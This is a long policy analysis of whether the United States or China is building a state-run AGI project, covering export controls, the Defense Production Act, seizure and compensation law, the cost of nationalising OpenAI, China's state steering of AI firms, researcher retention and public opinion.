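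The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it coordinates prosecutions and lawsuits over the misuse of AI and serves as the department's contact with Clayton's group. It is also meant to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

### Chips and Nvidia

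The most forceful measure of the autumn was a rule that aims to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Earlier export controhad restricted the sale of these chips to China but still allowed such rentals. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the new rule, which took effect on 19 November, although the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued it (BIS, 2026).

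Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Running for 100 days at the 40% efficiency Berg and Ho assumed, that many chips could do about an eighth of the computation used to train GPT-4, so the rule covers projects well below the frontier. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think chips sent there are likely to end up elsewhere. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

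The rule also repealed Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. The repeal removed a licence requirement for exporting the weights of advanced models (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Officials who saw model weights as similar to enriched uranium would probably have kept and strengthened that requirement. The June order shows that the government can still restrict particular models, but by November it was putting more effort into controlling hardware.

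Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned days before the rule came out, in a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to one of the company's customers. He soon returned, and Trump said that he had personally persuaded the board to reinstate Huang. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* cites a Washington Post report that Pete Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders discussed using the act as leverage. One official said they could have forced Nvidia to move production to military projects. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations happened. If the report is right, the officials wanted to use an emergency law to get a private company to reinstate its chief executive, partly to calm the stock market.

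### The three marks of a Manhattan Project

Berg and Ho defined an AI Manhattan Project by three features. By early December 2026, the United States had one of them:

| Mark | Present? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The government starts the project | No | It started the Genesis Mission, which is for science. Companies started all the known American efforts to build AGI |
| Private computing resources come under one organisation | No | Developers still own or rent their chips separately, and the Action Plan's priority access was for emergencies |
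| Spending reaches the Manhattan or Apollo share of GDP | Yes, with private money | AI-related investment was about 0.8% of GDP in early 2026, the same as NASA's share at its peak |

The third mark is weak evidence of a government project because Berg and Ho count total investment without asking who pays. Someone could also object that a definition devised for estimating compute leaves out the government's largest gain since 2024, which is influence over releases. The ladder of state control captures that better:

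| Measure | Highest rung it reached |
|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | Visibility through model tests; its emergency access to computers would be operational integration |
| Genesis Mission | None over the companies' own models, though they are partners in a state programme |
| Executive Order 14409 | Visibility, with a say in who gets early access |
| Fable 5 restriction | Conditional permission, by compulsion |
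| GPT-5.6 release and Gold Eagle | Conditional permission, at least in practice |
| Public stakes | Ownership, but only as a proposal |
| Accord and Executive Order 14434 | None so far |
| Super Intelligence Force | None so far, since it reviews and recommends |
| November chip rule | Conditional permission, for chips sent abroad |

Claude Gov and the other special models on classified networks come closest to the third rung in practice. But the military buys them as products, and the companies do their main research separately.

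### Soft nationalisation or support for private companies

A Cairo Review article concludes that soft nationalisation is already under way. Its author expects the leading developers to end up like the defence industry, privately owned but dependent on the state, with mandatory reporting, security clearances and government priority in a crisis. Government control might grow more through improvised responses, as with Fable 5, than through legislation, and a severe enough crisis could lead to outright state ownership. On this reading, the lack of a formal programme is not reassuring, because officials are already used to deciding when a model may go on sale.

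The other reading is that Washington is supporting private companies in a race it does not run. The Action Plan, the loose terms of the Accord and the effort to bring back Huang all fit this reading. So does the chip rule, which holds back foreign competitors but lets American companies keep their chips. The companies choose what to build and pay for it, although officials talk constantly about winning.

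The government has also loosened some controls. Trump dropped compulsory reporting, cut the draft order's 90 days to 30, lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 and removed the standing control on model weights. The ladder metaphor can obscure these reversals because it makes each new power look like a step towards ownership. The move towards greater control may still continue, because the Fable 5 precedent survives and Michael has threatened to use it again.

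The second reading better explains who builds frontier AI, while the first better explains who can stop a release. The powers that the government used in June slow down American developers, and RANE warns that they could help Chinese competitors win. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Washington was simply running a race. Soft nationalisation would become a government-led project only if officials started deciding what companies train or took control of the computers used for training, and there is no public evidence that they have done either.

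### Four possible triggers

The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington towards operational integration or beyond.

The first is a model that crosses a widely recognised threshold in cyber operations, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its developer admits that general release would be unsafe. Mythos met this description for cyber operations in April. This led to the early-access order and then the restriction of Fable 5, both well short of a takeover.

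Officials might also learn of a major training run or release too late, or be unable to evaluate it themselves. It isn't clear that either has happened. The warning about Fable 5 reportedly came from Amazon rather than from a government test. The Center for American Progress mentions recently disclosed hacking incidents involving rogue models, but doesn't say when the government learned of them. The Force is tasked with examining how incidents get reported, which at least suggests that officials are unsure they would find out in time.

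Military dependence, the third trigger, has partly occurred. Hegseth's demands on Anthropic were largely what The Cairo Review predicts from a military that relies on frontier models. But the Pentagon quickly switched to other suppliers, which suggests that it depends much less on any particular developer than on having a frontier model, and so has little need to seize a developer.

The fourth is a geopolitical shock, which could be a Chinese breakthrough, a serious loophole in controls on computing abroad, or evidence that a rival has integrated frontier models into its military in a threatening way. The November rule treats remote access as such a loophole, and the government responded with export licences.

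These triggers are so broad that some event will nearly always seem to fit one of them, so their partial occurrence is weaker evidence of a coming takeover than it first appears. The most important untested case is a Chinese breakthrough that American companies could not quickly match. How likely that is depends on what China is trying to build.

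## Whether China or any other state is running a rival project

China has at least one government-led project to build AGI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 with backing from the city government and two national ministries. It aims to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans. But private companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai build the Chinese models that compete with American ones. There is no public evidence that the state has ordered these companies to build AGI or put their chips under one organisation's control.

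China specialists disagree about whether Beijing is nevertheless racing to AGI. They have read much the same documents, and part of their disagreement is about a few words in them.

### What the plans promise

In March 2026 China's legislature approved a five-year plan for 2026–2030. The plan includes a promise to encourage work on AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI" (*15th Five-Year Plan*, Euclera's English translation). Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* describes this as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The consultancy thinks the cautious word "exploring" suggests that Beijing is not yet convinced that scaling up current methods is the only way to AGI, and perhaps does not want to tie national strategy to a contested idea.

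The promise has no date, budget or responsible agency. The planners set specific figures for other things, such as 110 GW of nuclear power and 500,000 base stations for advanced 5G. They promised only feasibility studies for very large AI computing clusters. Their firmest statement on general intelligence is in a list of brain research goals, which includes a commitment to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". That would be a different route from the one American companies are taking.

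The AI Plus initiative, which aims to spread AI through the whole economy, has clearer goals. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in August, calls for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. AI-powered phones and connected cars count as smart devices, so China could do well on this measure without AGI. The cabinet also supports research into several technical paths, without committing to one.

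### The dispute over Beijing's aims

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the Chinese government considers AGI a top priority and treats frontier research and the spread of AI as parts of one strategy. The evidence goes back to a 2017 national plan that listed "general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" among its research topics. The city of Beijing adopted measures for AGI in 2023, Anhui province had a three-year plan, and Shanghai started its own programme in April 2025. That month, Xi Jinping told the Politburo to win the advantage in AI.

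The local programmes are real, but the case for a national AGI goal depends heavily on inference. The think tank concedes that Xi did not use the term in his 2018 speech on AI, and it reads his 2025 remarks as a tacit endorsement. It also counts AI Plus's adoption targets as linked to AGI. Local governments seem to have used the term loosely. More than 120 businesses entered a "general AI" competition in Inner Mongolia in 2023, and probably few of them were building a system that could match people at most cognitive tasks.

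Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke took the opposite view in The Wire China in September 2025. They found that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and thought current methods were a promising step towards it but probably not enough. They saw no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project. They also wrote that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target, though this is slightly less true under the new plan.

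Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, agree that China is ahead of the United States in putting AI to use, but deny that it has given up on AGI. They say the state is backing several routes at once, including brain-inspired systems and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* reports that in 2021 a state research institute, the telecoms company Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a platform for AGI. The city is now testing the embodied approach, and there are plans to extend it nationwide. These projects are better evidence of state interest than a phrase in a speech. They also suggest that an outsider who watches only large language models might miss a Chinese breakthrough.

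Ambitious statements by company executives are weak evidence of a state project, in China as in the United States. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", though he suspects that most Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* cautions that such remarks often reflect personal views, because many companies have no agreed definition of AGI.

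These positions are closer than their headlines suggest. One can accept that Chinese state bodies want AGI and still doubt that they are racing, since a race implies urgency and a willingness to give up other things for speed. Beijing's actions on chips therefore reveal more about whether it is racing than its wording does.

### Chips, money and the gap with American models

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Trump administration later agreed to let Nvidia sell China a fairly powerful chip, the H200. According to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Trump then said Beijing was refusing to let Chinese companies buy it because "they want to develop their own". USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) also reports that officials are pressing laboratories to use domestic hardware.

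A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought the first to build it would win, would probably take every chip it could get. China's leaders seem to have accepted slower progress now in return for a supply that Washington can't cut off. That choice makes more sense if they expect the contest to last for decades. It is the best evidence against a Chinese sprint to AGI, though Trump's account of their motives is second-hand and they could change course quickly.

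The research firm IDC estimates that domestic chipmakers hold 41% of China's market for AI accelerators, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. This share of sales can rise without any increase in domestic output if foreign chips stop arriving. In the five-year plan, officials promise "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits. Trivium China expects more subsidies and cheap credit, but thinks a state can do only so much to speed up chip development.

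Epoch AI's figures imply a rough upper limit on China's computing power. If the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute, China and every other country share the remaining 28%, or a little under 6 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is about a fifth of what Berg and Ho's American project would use. Still, a state project might appeal to Beijing more than to Washington, because China could roughly match the compute OpenAI had at that date by using all its chips on one model, even if it held only a third of that 28%. The plan's nationwide system for monitoring and scheduling computing power could help officials find the chips, although training one model on different makes of chip in distant cities would be hard.

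Chinese state spending on AI is large but well below American private spending. enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, relaying a *New York Times* report, cites an estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of less than $8 billion a year. Private investors put $285 billion into American AI in 2025 alone. That year, the Chinese government and state banks pledged additional funding of hundreds of billions of dollars, so the earlier average understates what they can now spend. A technology park near Beijing, which Xi visited in February 2026, gives companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars.

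Chinese models remain months behind American ones. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months at cyber tasks. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian of GovAI, a research organisation, finds most of China's supposed advantages weak. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips and memory. Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at American institutions in 2025. Qian also reports that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, and that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

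The value of state data is more contested. Trivium China thinks companies could gain a meaningful edge if the state opened its enormous stores to them. Qian answers that progress increasingly comes from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model particular skills. This stage needs specialised material that officials can't produce just by opening their archives.

Chip shortages also make China's aims harder to judge. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI partly to constraints on the industry and partly to official policy. A company that can't get enough chips for the largest models has good reason to work on cheap models and practical uses, whatever it would prefer to build. If domestic chips improved enough, companies and officials might become much more interested in racing.

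### State steering

The Cairo Review's essay on nationalisation describes the Chinese approach as "state steering". Officials have many ways to influence a private company without owning it:

| Tool | How officials use it |
|---|---|
| Registration | Developers file a model and pass a security assessment before they offer it to the public |
| Data and security reviews | Regulators investigate how a company handles data or where it sends it |
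| Procurement | Public bodies buy computing services and AI products, and so reward companies that fit official priorities |
| Computing power | The state builds data centres, subsidises access and wants to schedule capacity nationally |
| State companies and capital | State-owned firms and funds draw private developers into joint projects |
| Guidance | Party bodies and ministries tell managers what they expect, often informally |

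Registration alone puts China on the second rung of the ladder of state control, which is conditional permission. The United States reached that rung for a few models in 2026 by improvising, whereas the Chinese state routinely has a say over public releases. In September 2026 China's cyberspace regulator was also reportedly reviewing whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026).

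The Chinese government influences releases and hardware but, like the US government, does not appear to choose the architecture of models. Its planners promise leading companies more freedom to decide their own technical route. The USCC notes that several Chinese developers are accused of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the output of someone else's. As of April 2026, Chinese leaders were pressing laboratories about chips but had not pressed these developers to stop distilling. Officials do shape what models may say by requiring chatbots to follow the Communist Party's positions, much as the Pentagon tried to shape what Claude may do. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) uses the term "managed pluralism", which suits a system in which several companies compete within limits that the state sets.

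### Why Beijing might not want to own a laboratory

Beijing can already steer companies, so it would gain less than Washington would from seizing one. A seizure might also do considerable harm, because leading laboratories depend on a small number of engineers, open exchange with foreign researchers and competition with one another. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalised laboratory could lose its best people and slow down even if it had privileged access to state computers. Officials seem to be aware of this risk. The State Council's AI Plus guidelines encourage companies to keep talent with shares and stock options, which would be hard to offer in a government department. The Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025 also promises private businesses better protection of their rights.

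Such a law is weak protection against a determined Party leadership, and the state has recently tightened its control over AI researchers. In March 2025 officials reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States. By 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed permission to go abroad, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Beijing had long imposed similar limits on nuclear scientists. In September it extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives.

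A simpler explanation for these limits is that Beijing fears losing engineers to American companies, which offer enormous salaries. Someone who suspects a secret weapons programme could still reasonably cite the limits as evidence. Chinese officials were alarmed when Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, for $2 billion. They demanded that Meta undo the purchase and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China. The limits show that Beijing treats leading engineers as strategic assets, but they may also make the best students leave earlier in their careers, before they need permission.

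A Cairo Review essay lists several situations in which Beijing might take stronger control, including a war or severe crisis over Taiwan and a laboratory that becomes indispensable but resists official guidance. Even then, the essay predicts that Beijing would turn to tighter licensing, compulsory government access and control over computing power before outright seizure.

### The army and the limits of public evidence

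The Chinese army plainly wants AI. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the five-year plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI, autonomous systems and networked information. Exhibits at the technology park that Xi visited included chips designed for nuclear missiles. Military demand for AI products does not show that officers are directing work on general models.

According to The Cairo Review, there is no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories have been deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American agencies use Claude and its competitors. But this lack of evidence means less than it would in the United States, because a Chinese company could hardly sue the army and put their dealings on the public record, as Anthropic did.

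A frontier training run would be even harder to hide in China than in the United States, because chips are scarcer there. An outsider can be fairly confident that no such run was taking up most of the country's chips in 2026, but much less confident about a small institute working on brain-inspired AI or a military programme that adapts open-weight models.

### Other governments

Other governments had announced far smaller efforts by 2025. That April, the European Commission proposed up to five AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Even together, they would have less than 2% of the chips in Berg and Ho's project. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened the same year, has about 5,400.

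Abu Dhabi has gone further in model development. Its state-funded Technology Innovation Institute trained and released a large model, Falcon 180B, in 2023. The model's published size and training data imply that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute for Grok 4. The Stargate UAE campus, announced in 2025, is a much bigger investment, but it is meant largely to provide computing power for OpenAI. These governments are buying a place in the supply chain, and none of these projects would put them in a race to AGI with the United States or China.

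### How each side's beliefs could start a race

A government can race against a rival that doesn't exist, as the German bomb project showed. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do, even if they are wrong. Sarah Kreps adds that the years before AGI are especially dangerous because governments will be unsure how far their rivals have got and what they intend. She thinks a faster and more open race might reduce that danger, but Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger because it leads developers to neglect safety.

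US export controls show how this can happen without anyone planning a race:

1. Washington restricts chip sales in order to keep its lead.
2. Chinese leaders conclude that they can't rely on foreign suppliers and step up work on domestic chips.
3. Americans point to that work as evidence that China is racing, and ask for tighter controls.

Each side can defend its own steps as precautions. When Chinese planners adopted "unconventional measures", an article in *Study Times*, the journal of the Central Party School, justified them by pointing to what foreign governments were doing. According to Trivium China, the article's examples included the US CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories, and "Project Genesis", presumably the Genesis Mission. The mission's first round of funding was small, so American comparisons with the Manhattan Project may have led Chinese readers to overestimate it.

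American officials cite China just as readily. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* quotes Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, on an "AI arms race", and also quotes OpenAI's claim that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". In September 2026, Trump complained of a "conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and promised that the United States would stay ahead. Dario Amodei said that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies could slow down. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, so any Chinese progress can become a reason to speed up.

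Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that American companies are mostly racing one another and use China as a justification when they lobby against regulation. There is surely some truth in this, since invoking China is useful to companies that want permits and fewer rules. But the officials who repeat the companies' argument may sincerely believe it, and whether they do makes little difference to whether a race starts.

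At a conference in July 2026, Xi said that AI must remain under human control. He also called for opposition to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) interprets as criticism of the chip controls. When Amodei proposed slowing frontier AI in September, the nationalist newspaper *Global Times* suspected a hidden agenda against China's AI industry, according to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026). The suspicion had some basis, because Amodei also wanted to keep the democracies' lead over China as large as possible.

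Not all of this is misunderstanding. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned on 13 September that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten critical Chinese infrastructure. If the National Security Agency really has used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, he was right to worry. But he would be wrong to conclude that Washington must also be directing an AGI project. Chinese analysts have already taken the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that the American government will not let a company's principles constrain it.

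The Cairo Review's lists of what could trigger a government takeover of AI laboratories in the United States and China are worryingly similar. A breakthrough in either country could push the other's government to take control of its own laboratories. Companies in either country could therefore, by succeeding, prompt the rival project that their own government feared.

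## Obstacles at home: law, money, staff and voters

If a Chinese breakthrough frightened Washington into taking control of American AI laboratories, the president would need legal power over the companies, money to pay their owners, researchers who agreed to stay, and a Congress that kept supporting the work for years. Existing law would let him direct much of what the companies produce, but taking ownership of them would almost certainly require an act of Congress.

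### What the Defense Production Act allows

The obvious legal tool is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. A day later, Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the act's reach depends on what the government demands. Officials routinely use Title I of the act to put government orders first. It also lets the president make a company accept a contract, and allocate goods and services on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as aluminium and copper.

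The government could easily defend in court an order giving it priority access to Claude. The legality of an order to supply Claude without usage limits is less clear. The government could argue that this is the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could reply that it sells no such product. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favours the government on this question.

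An order to retrain the model would have a weaker legal basis. Federal regulations generally allow a company to refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, and a retrained model looks like a new product. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also require an agency that claims a vast power to point to clear wording from Congress. Anthropic could add that its training decisions are a form of speech, which would raise unsettled questions under the First Amendment. The act therefore gives the government clearer power to decide who gets a model first than to decide how it is trained, so military planners can't count on directing the design.

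For a full project, chips would matter more than any single model. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the government might use the allocation power to take up so much computing capacity that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would keep their shareholders, but only one project would remain. She concedes that this is legally contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

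According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that he can't meet defence needs in another way without seriously disrupting the civilian market. AI chips would probably qualify, but a trained model is hard to call scarce because its owner can copy it at almost no cost.

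The act doesn't let the president seize a company. The 1950 version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The remaining powers depend on regular renewal. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times and has let it lapse at least twice in the last 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. The next deadline was 30 September 2026. Pentagon leaders reportedly discussed using the act over Nvidia that November, so they presumably thought they could still use it.

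A House bill to extend the act for five years would allow Title I orders only in a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. The president can declare a national emergency himself, which weakens the limit.

In February, the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that Hegseth would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind the act if he turned it against American companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Losing that consensus is a serious risk for a law that Congress must renew every few years. Still, threatening to use the act can work even if the order would fail in court. Refusing an order can bring criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expects a company to obey under protest and ask a judge to suspend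 the order within days.

### Seizure, compensation and secrecy

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills because steelworkers were about to strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the president had no such power. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. The usual test of presidential power now comes from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised what he does, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes.

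A president who seized OpenAI by decree would arguably have a weaker legal case than Truman had in 1952. The Defense Production Act still gave Truman the power to requisition property, though his administration considered it too slow to use. Congress has since let that power lapse.

But the courts might act too late to matter. Truman gave the mills back as soon as he lost, eight weeks after seizing them. An agency could copy a laboratory's model weights in that time, and returning the laboratory would not undo that. The D.C. Circuit's reluctance to disturb the military's AI supply during the war with Iran also suggests that judges might not move as fast as they did in 1952.

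Congress could supply the missing authority, as it has before. President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a law Congress had passed in 1916. Congress then guaranteed the owners an income until the government returned the railways in 1920.

Whatever the route, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes, and courts usually measure this by market value. In 1984 the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* that trade secrets can count as property, so an owner could probably claim compensation for weights and training methods as well as buildings. The government can use a patented invention without permission, and the owner can only sue for payment afterwards.

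The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the natural model for a secrecy law. It gave a civilian commission a monopoly on fissile material and the plants that made it. It also treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thought of it, whoever they worked for. A similar law for AI could cover unpublished training methods and the weights of the most capable models.

When the Atomic Energy Act passed in 1946, however, the government already owned nearly everything it covered. But much of the knowledge behind frontier AI is in published papers, open-weight models and the heads of people in several countries. Secrecy was hard to enforce even for the hydrogen bomb. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how the bomb worked, but dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

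At least one bill mentions nationalisation. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The department would also have to propose options, including "potential nationalization", for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The bill would only commission a plan. Because the options include prevention, a government that nationalised a laboratory under such a plan might do so to stop its work.

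### The price of a takeover

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. For comparison, the administration requested $1.1 trillion for defence in fiscal year 2027 through ordinary appropriations and $350 billion through a separate budget procedure, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Congress still had to settle both requests in mid-November.

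$1.4 trillion ÷ ($1.1 trillion + $0.35 trillion) ≈ 0.97

Buying OpenAI alone would therefore cost about as much as the Pentagon's full budget request for a year, or nearly six years of spending at Apollo's share of GDP. The purchase would include few chips.

In one respect, this comparison makes a purchase look harder than it would be, because the government could pay in bonds over many years and would own something that might earn money. But a merged project would also need Anthropic and the AI laboratory at Google, which is hard to separate from the rest of the company.

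| Arrangement | Cost to the government | Share of the 2027 defence request |
|---|---|---|
| Buy all of OpenAI | $1.4 trillion | 97% |
| Buy 10%, the size of its stake in Intel | $140 billion | 10% |
| Accept 5% as a gift | Nothing, for shares worth $70 billion | None |
| All DPA funding requested for 2027, for every industry | $30.4 billion | 2% |
| One of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts for frontier AI | Up to $200 million | Under 0.02% |

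The gift in the table is Sam Altman's idea. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* relays a July 2026 report that he had discussed proposing to give the government a 5% stake in OpenAI, and had suggested that other leading AI companies contribute the same to a public fund.

By December 2026 the Trump administration held minority stakes in 41 companies, about twice as many as in June, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The Intel stake, up to $8.9 billion for roughly 10%, accounts for most of the money. That price implies that Intel was worth about a sixteenth of the valuation OpenAI was seeking, so it is a poor guide to what a stake in a leading AI developer would cost.

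The government might take a stake in Nvidia next. Trump said in November that he had thought about it, though he worried that it might expose the government to claims of insider trading. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that Nvidia doesn't need government aid, as Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reports. Trump also holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, which would make any deal look bad even if his lawyers arranged it carefully.

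A government can gain some control over a company for much less than it would cost to own it. In 2025 the U.S. government got a "golden share" in U.S. Steel when it approved the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan. The share lets the government veto some corporate decisions. Officials who control export licences and permits could ask an AI company for a similar veto, which would let the government put conditions on what the company may do, at almost no cost.

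Defence contractors are another precedent. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) lists the ways the United States controls companies such as Lockheed Martin without owning shares in them. The government is their main customer, grants their staff security clearances, restricts what they can share with foreigners, posts its employees in their factories and can block foreign investors. Most of this would work on AI companies too, but the government lacks the power of a main customer over them, since Anthropic could afford to lose its military contract.

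The government could afford to take ownership of an AI developer after a crash. In September 2008 it took control of the failing mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac under a law Congress had passed that July, and it got the right to buy 79.9% of their ordinary shares for almost nothing. Schneier and Sanders want nationalisation in that kind of situation, after investors have given up. Ownership would be least affordable when AGI looks close, which is when Aschenbrenner expects the government to act.

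### Keeping the researchers

A company could hand over its weights in an afternoon, but the project would need the company's researchers to build the next model. Many of them come from abroad. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. It found that 38% of the top-tier researchers working in the United States had taken their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, since many of these people have become Americans.

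Researchers who aren't US citizens would struggle to join a classified project. A 1995 executive order limits full security clearances to citizens. An agency can give a foreign expert limited access, but only to material that the United States could release to that person's government. For a Chinese citizen, this rules out anything important. Clearances are also slow, as Anthropic found.

The Manhattan Project employed many emigrant scientists. German-born Hans Bethe ran the theoretical physics division at Los Alamos, and Enrico Fermi had left Italy in 1938. But the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs was also an emigrant. An AGI project would face the same choice between talent and secrecy, and a larger share of the talent would come from the main rival.

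Pay is an awkward problem but probably a solvable one. Federal salary scales cap most civil servants' pay at a little under $200,000 a year, while Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million in 2025. The federal scales don't apply to Los Alamos staff because a contractor runs the laboratory and employs them. Congress caps how much of one person's pay a contractor can charge to the government, but agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers.

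If the government paid shareholders market value, it would find it even harder to keep staff. Researchers at the leading companies own a lot of stock, so many of them could afford to retire just when the government most needed them to stay.

It is unclear whether staff would leave. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft after the board dismissed Altman. This showed that a laboratory's staff can act together within days, but Microsoft had offered them jobs doing the same work. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Maven. Only about a dozen are known to have resigned, though Google did let the contract expire.

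If the government took most of the country's chips, researchers would have few other places in America to do frontier work, so some would stay in the project. Aschenbrenner thought a few hundred people would be enough. The project could therefore survive many resignations, but not necessarily the loss of the people who knew how to run the largest training runs.

### Voters and neighbours

American voters don't seem eager for a race. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults which of two priorities the government should put first. Eighty percent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Large majorities in both parties chose the rules, including 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats.

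The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, surveyed 2,000 adults that autumn. Of these, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute wanted that result, and respondents may never have thought about the subject before, so I give more weight to Gallup's poll, which had broadly similar findings.

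Neither result rules out a government project. The choice Gallup offered didn't mention China, and a frightening event could change opinion quickly. Someone who wants AI to develop slowly under strict rules might even support state control if the state used it to slow development. But the polls do count against a project in which Congress spends trillions to build AGI first.

The evidence on public ownership is less solid. David Sacks, who opposes it, admits that Senator Sanders's proposal appeals even to conservatives. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, told an interviewer in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize", as Lichtenberg reports. Karp was urging other executives to stop boasting about layoffs, so he had a reason to exaggerate the threat. And people who support receiving shares for free may not support paying $1.4 trillion for them.

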